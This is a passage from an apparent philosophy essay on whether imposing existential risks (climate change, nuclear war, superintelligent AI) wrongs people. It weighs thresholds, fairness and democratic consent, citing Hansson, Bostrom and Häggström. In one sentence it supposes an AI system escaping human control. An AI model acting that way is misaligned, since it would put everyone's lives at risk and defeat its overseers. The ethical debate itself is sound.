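The missing threshold affects how people use the comparison. One in six is above any limit that a defender of this right would be likely to propose, so a speaker who mentions roulette without giving a number, as Guterres did, suggests similar odds as well as a similar wrong. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change is lower than one in six but far higher than the risk from toast, and a threshold would have to settle whether it is high enough to violate the right.

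Smith proposes separating two ideas of risk, one based on probability and the other on what would normally happen. A revolver can kill someone while working as it should, whereas a toaster normally has to malfunction to do so. Applied to existential risk, this distinction would put a nuclear war caused by a false alarm closer to the toaster, because several safeguards would have to fail. An AI system that escaped control because nobody had known how to control it would be closer to the revolver. Exposing people to one danger could then wrong them more seriously than exposing them to another that is equally probable.

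Sven Ove Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, presumes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk. He allows exceptions when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Road traffic can meet this condition, because drivers who endanger one another also benefit from being able to drive. Climate change seems to fail it. Guterres said that the richest 1 percent emit as much as two-thirds of humanity, while the people least responsible are hit hardest. His Russian roulette comparison is much stronger as a complaint about who imposes the risk than as a statement of the odds. Nuclear deterrence may also fail the condition, since a war, as Rees noted, would have devastated countries far from those that faced a direct threat.

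Adding up everybody's gains and losses leaves such complaints out. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* explains that a theory that does this makes no moral distinction between risking one's own life for some advantage and risking another person's. Bostrom's population-wide averages don't make this distinction either, although he acknowledges that people's interests differ. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, while people who are young and satisfied with their lives have reason to wait. Unlike surgery, which can be scheduled separately for each patient, superintelligence would arrive for everyone on the same date.

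To test the need for consent, Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it begins to rise. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers, and any sane passenger would refuse. A company about to release a powerful AI system doesn't know the odds, is risking far more lives, and has asked almost nobody. Unlike the gunman in the philosophers' case, the driver and the company's staff would die along with everyone else. That gives them a motive to be careful, but they still need the others' consent.

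Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely, but a report on their calculations still called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and scientists now know that it could not have ignited the atmosphere. In the Russian roulette analogy, this is like pulling the trigger of an empty gun without being sure that it is empty.

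Asking everyone on Earth for permission would not work either. Häggström recognises that no large project could ever proceed if each person had a veto, but without a veto, individuals cannot opt out of a risk that others accept. He therefore asks for collective, democratic consent from a well-informed public. *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all. A majority vote would be far better than no vote, but it would still expose the minority to a risk they had rejected, and future generations could not take part.

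The analogy supports a complaint about imposed risk only if the speaker makes clear who is imposing the risk and who bears it. "Humanity is playing Russian roulette" obscures this by implying that everyone chose to play. Russell's complaint is just as strong without the analogy: companies are trying to build systems that some of their own leaders think have at least a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and they have not asked the public.
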